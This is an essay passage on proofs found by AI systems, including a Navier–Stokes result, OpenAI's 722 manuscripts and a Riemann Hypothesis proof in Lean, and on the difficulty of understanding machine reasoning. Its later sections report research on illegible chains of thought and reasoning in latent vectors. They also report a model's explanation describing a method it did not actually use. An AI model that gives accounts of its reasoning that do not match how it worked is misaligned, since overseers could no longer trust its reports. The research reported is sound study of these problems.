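Well before language models could write proofs, other computer programs were producing proofs too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it is impossible to colour every whole number red or blue without making some Pythagorean triple all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured without such a triple, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. Since there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, they used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce the problem to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer ruled out in two days.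 The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

Anyone can follow the plan of that proof, which is to divide the problem into cases and show that each one fails. But the plan doesn't explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than another number. There may be no explanation shorter than the cases themselves, as with the table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof can be checked mechanically, while an intelligible proof requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. An argument can also be intelligible without being a logical proof, if it conveys a grand idea but leaves gaps. De Toffoli and Duede think that a problem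 isn't really solved until it has a proof of both kinds.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean formalisation.

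Some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them all. The finished paper has only 166 pages, but mathematicians found it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. He and James Maynard of Oxford both said they had so far learned little from it. Most mathematicians still believed the result because the Lean code compiled.

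Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, though many had assumed that the code supported the paper. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is harder than telling whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in general. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

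This makes the paper harder to learn from. A reader stuck on a step in a certified proof knows that the step is right and that she has missed something, but if the certificate is for a different argument, the step might be wrong. Mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to trust the explanation they were trying to understand.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had warned on September 3 that an AI solution might keep the problem from leading to further advances. He did not think the answer itself would greatly change how people model the weather, for example. He saw much of the problem's value in the ideas that mathematicians expected to need to solve it.

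### Seven hundred papers at once

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

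OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* cites a Retraction Watch report that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. People can find out whether the other proofs are right only by understanding them well enough to check them.

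Even specialists have found superhuman machine reasoning difficult to follow. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems was among those solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Some of the difficulty is bad writing, which has little to do with how alien the reasoning is. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, suggests that people can improve the writing. For that release, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts before it formalised them. A few people can do that for ten results, but hardly for hundreds that arrive on the same day. A mathematician who took a month to digest each of the 372 families would need 31 years.

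### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, if the hypothesis is true, the count stays as close to the estimate as it can.

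On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

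Code that compiles may still prove the wrong statement. If a file defined a prime as a number both larger and smaller than 1, there would be no primes, and any claim about all primes would be trivially true. Eight days before the announcement, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard had listed questions to ask about a machine's proof: whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. On November 21 the Lean community reported that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Lean's main library, and that several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. The community expressed "full confidence" in the result.

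Alpöge does not fully understand the proof himself. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, quotes him admitting that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who had found the right book in a library of every possible book. Calegari thought work on the hypothesis could now begin.

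Alpöge did understand where the search started. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he chose to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting. The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Claude then suggested how long a chain of transformations called theta lifts should be. Alpöge was amazed, but he knew what a theta lift was and could say what the chain was for.

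*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new results, all produced with heavy help from AI, by how well people have digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first and is in a form that people can read. A stronger Navier–Stokes result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, in which no outside force acts on the fluid, comes second. Its paper still needs rewriting, but the plan is clear: find an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact one lies close to it. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes last, though a first look suggested that it draws on known parts of number theory and geometry.

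So far, the difficulty with the Riemann proof seems to come from its length and disorder, not from concepts that nobody could form. A Lean proof could hardly contain a concept that is strictly impossible for people to form, because every definition in it reduces to a few basic notions people already understand. But it could contain thousands of definitions whose purpose nobody sees. Someone could unpack each of them correctly and, like Poincaré's reader, still not see what they are for.

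Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. If they do, people may understand the theorem through a proof quite different from the one the machine found. It would then be unclear whether they had understood the machine's reasoning or replaced it with their own.

A few months of difficulty with a proof is also weak evidence that people can never understand it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to write out the details. If Deutsch is right that people can understand whatever can be explained, they will eventually understand the Riemann proof too. But if machines produce proofs faster than people can work through them, the share of known mathematics that anyone understands could shrink, even if people could understand any single proof.

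Machines already read proofs faster than people do. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil reported about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Reading a model's own words

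A finished proof may look different from the reasoning that led to it. To follow that reasoning, people would have to read the chain of thought, but companies often publish only edited versions. For its October release, OpenAI provided abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families.

Reward-based training doesn't require a chain of thought to be readable. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reward without first training it on worked examples, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

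Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models. Except for Claude, they sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. Yet when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed.

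The strange passages may be a kind of shorthand. A mathematician's rough notes are often unreadable to anyone else, even though her colleagues know every idea in them. If a model uses an odd word consistently, readers could learn what it stands for, but if the word merely gives the network another round of computation, it may not mean anything. The models studied are from 2025, and later training may have made chains of thought clearer or stranger.

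A model's explanation can also be in clear English and still describe a method the model didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it added 36 and 59.

### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have tried to remove words from a model's reasoning. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model called Coconut. At each step, an ordinary language model converts an internal vector, or list of numbers, into a token and then takes that token as input. Coconut uses the vector itself as its next input.

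A vector can carry far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. Each of Coconut's vectors has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it could in principle hold 12,288 bits, though the model may use only a small part of that.

Hao and colleagues found that a vector could represent several possible next steps at once. They asked the model how far someone runs in a week if he does 3 sprints of 60 metres on each of 3 days, which can be solved by starting with either 3 × 3 = 9 or 3 × 60 = 180. When they translated the model's first vector into its most likely tokens, both 9 and 180 appeared. On logic problems that required searching through many paths, Coconut was right 97% of the time, compared with about 78% for the same model using a written chain of thought. On school mathematics it did worse, at 34% compared with 43%.

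In this example, people could work out what the vector meant because it combined two steps that each had a familiar name. Translating vectors into likely words works less well as a model's concepts become less like ours. The translation always produces some words, even if none of them fits.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, propose inventing new words when no existing ones fit. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding a machine as a communication problem. They think a good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

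Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only the numbers in the network that represent it, until the model responds to the word as intended. They made one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made the answers more varied.

Both words were used to teach the machine something that people already understood. Teaching a person one of the machine's concepts is harder, because she can't learn it by having someone adjust the numbers for one word in her head. If all she knows about a word is that it names whatever the model is representing, she understands it no better than Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish".

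In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words. They tested each explanation by giving it to a model in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations passed even though they contained words that, to people, seemed unrelated to the concept. An explanation can therefore work well for a model and still mean little to a human reader.

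Examples may teach a machine's concept better than definitions do, as they seem to have done for the grandmasters. A chess player can test whether she understands a new concept by choosing a move and comparing it with AlphaZero's. Similarly, someone learning a new word from a language model could try to predict which sentences the model would apply it to. If she became reliable on sentences she hadn't seen, she would have learned at least how to use the word. If she never improved, the concept might be beyond her, but the examples might also be badly chosen, or the word might cover things that can't be usefully summarized.
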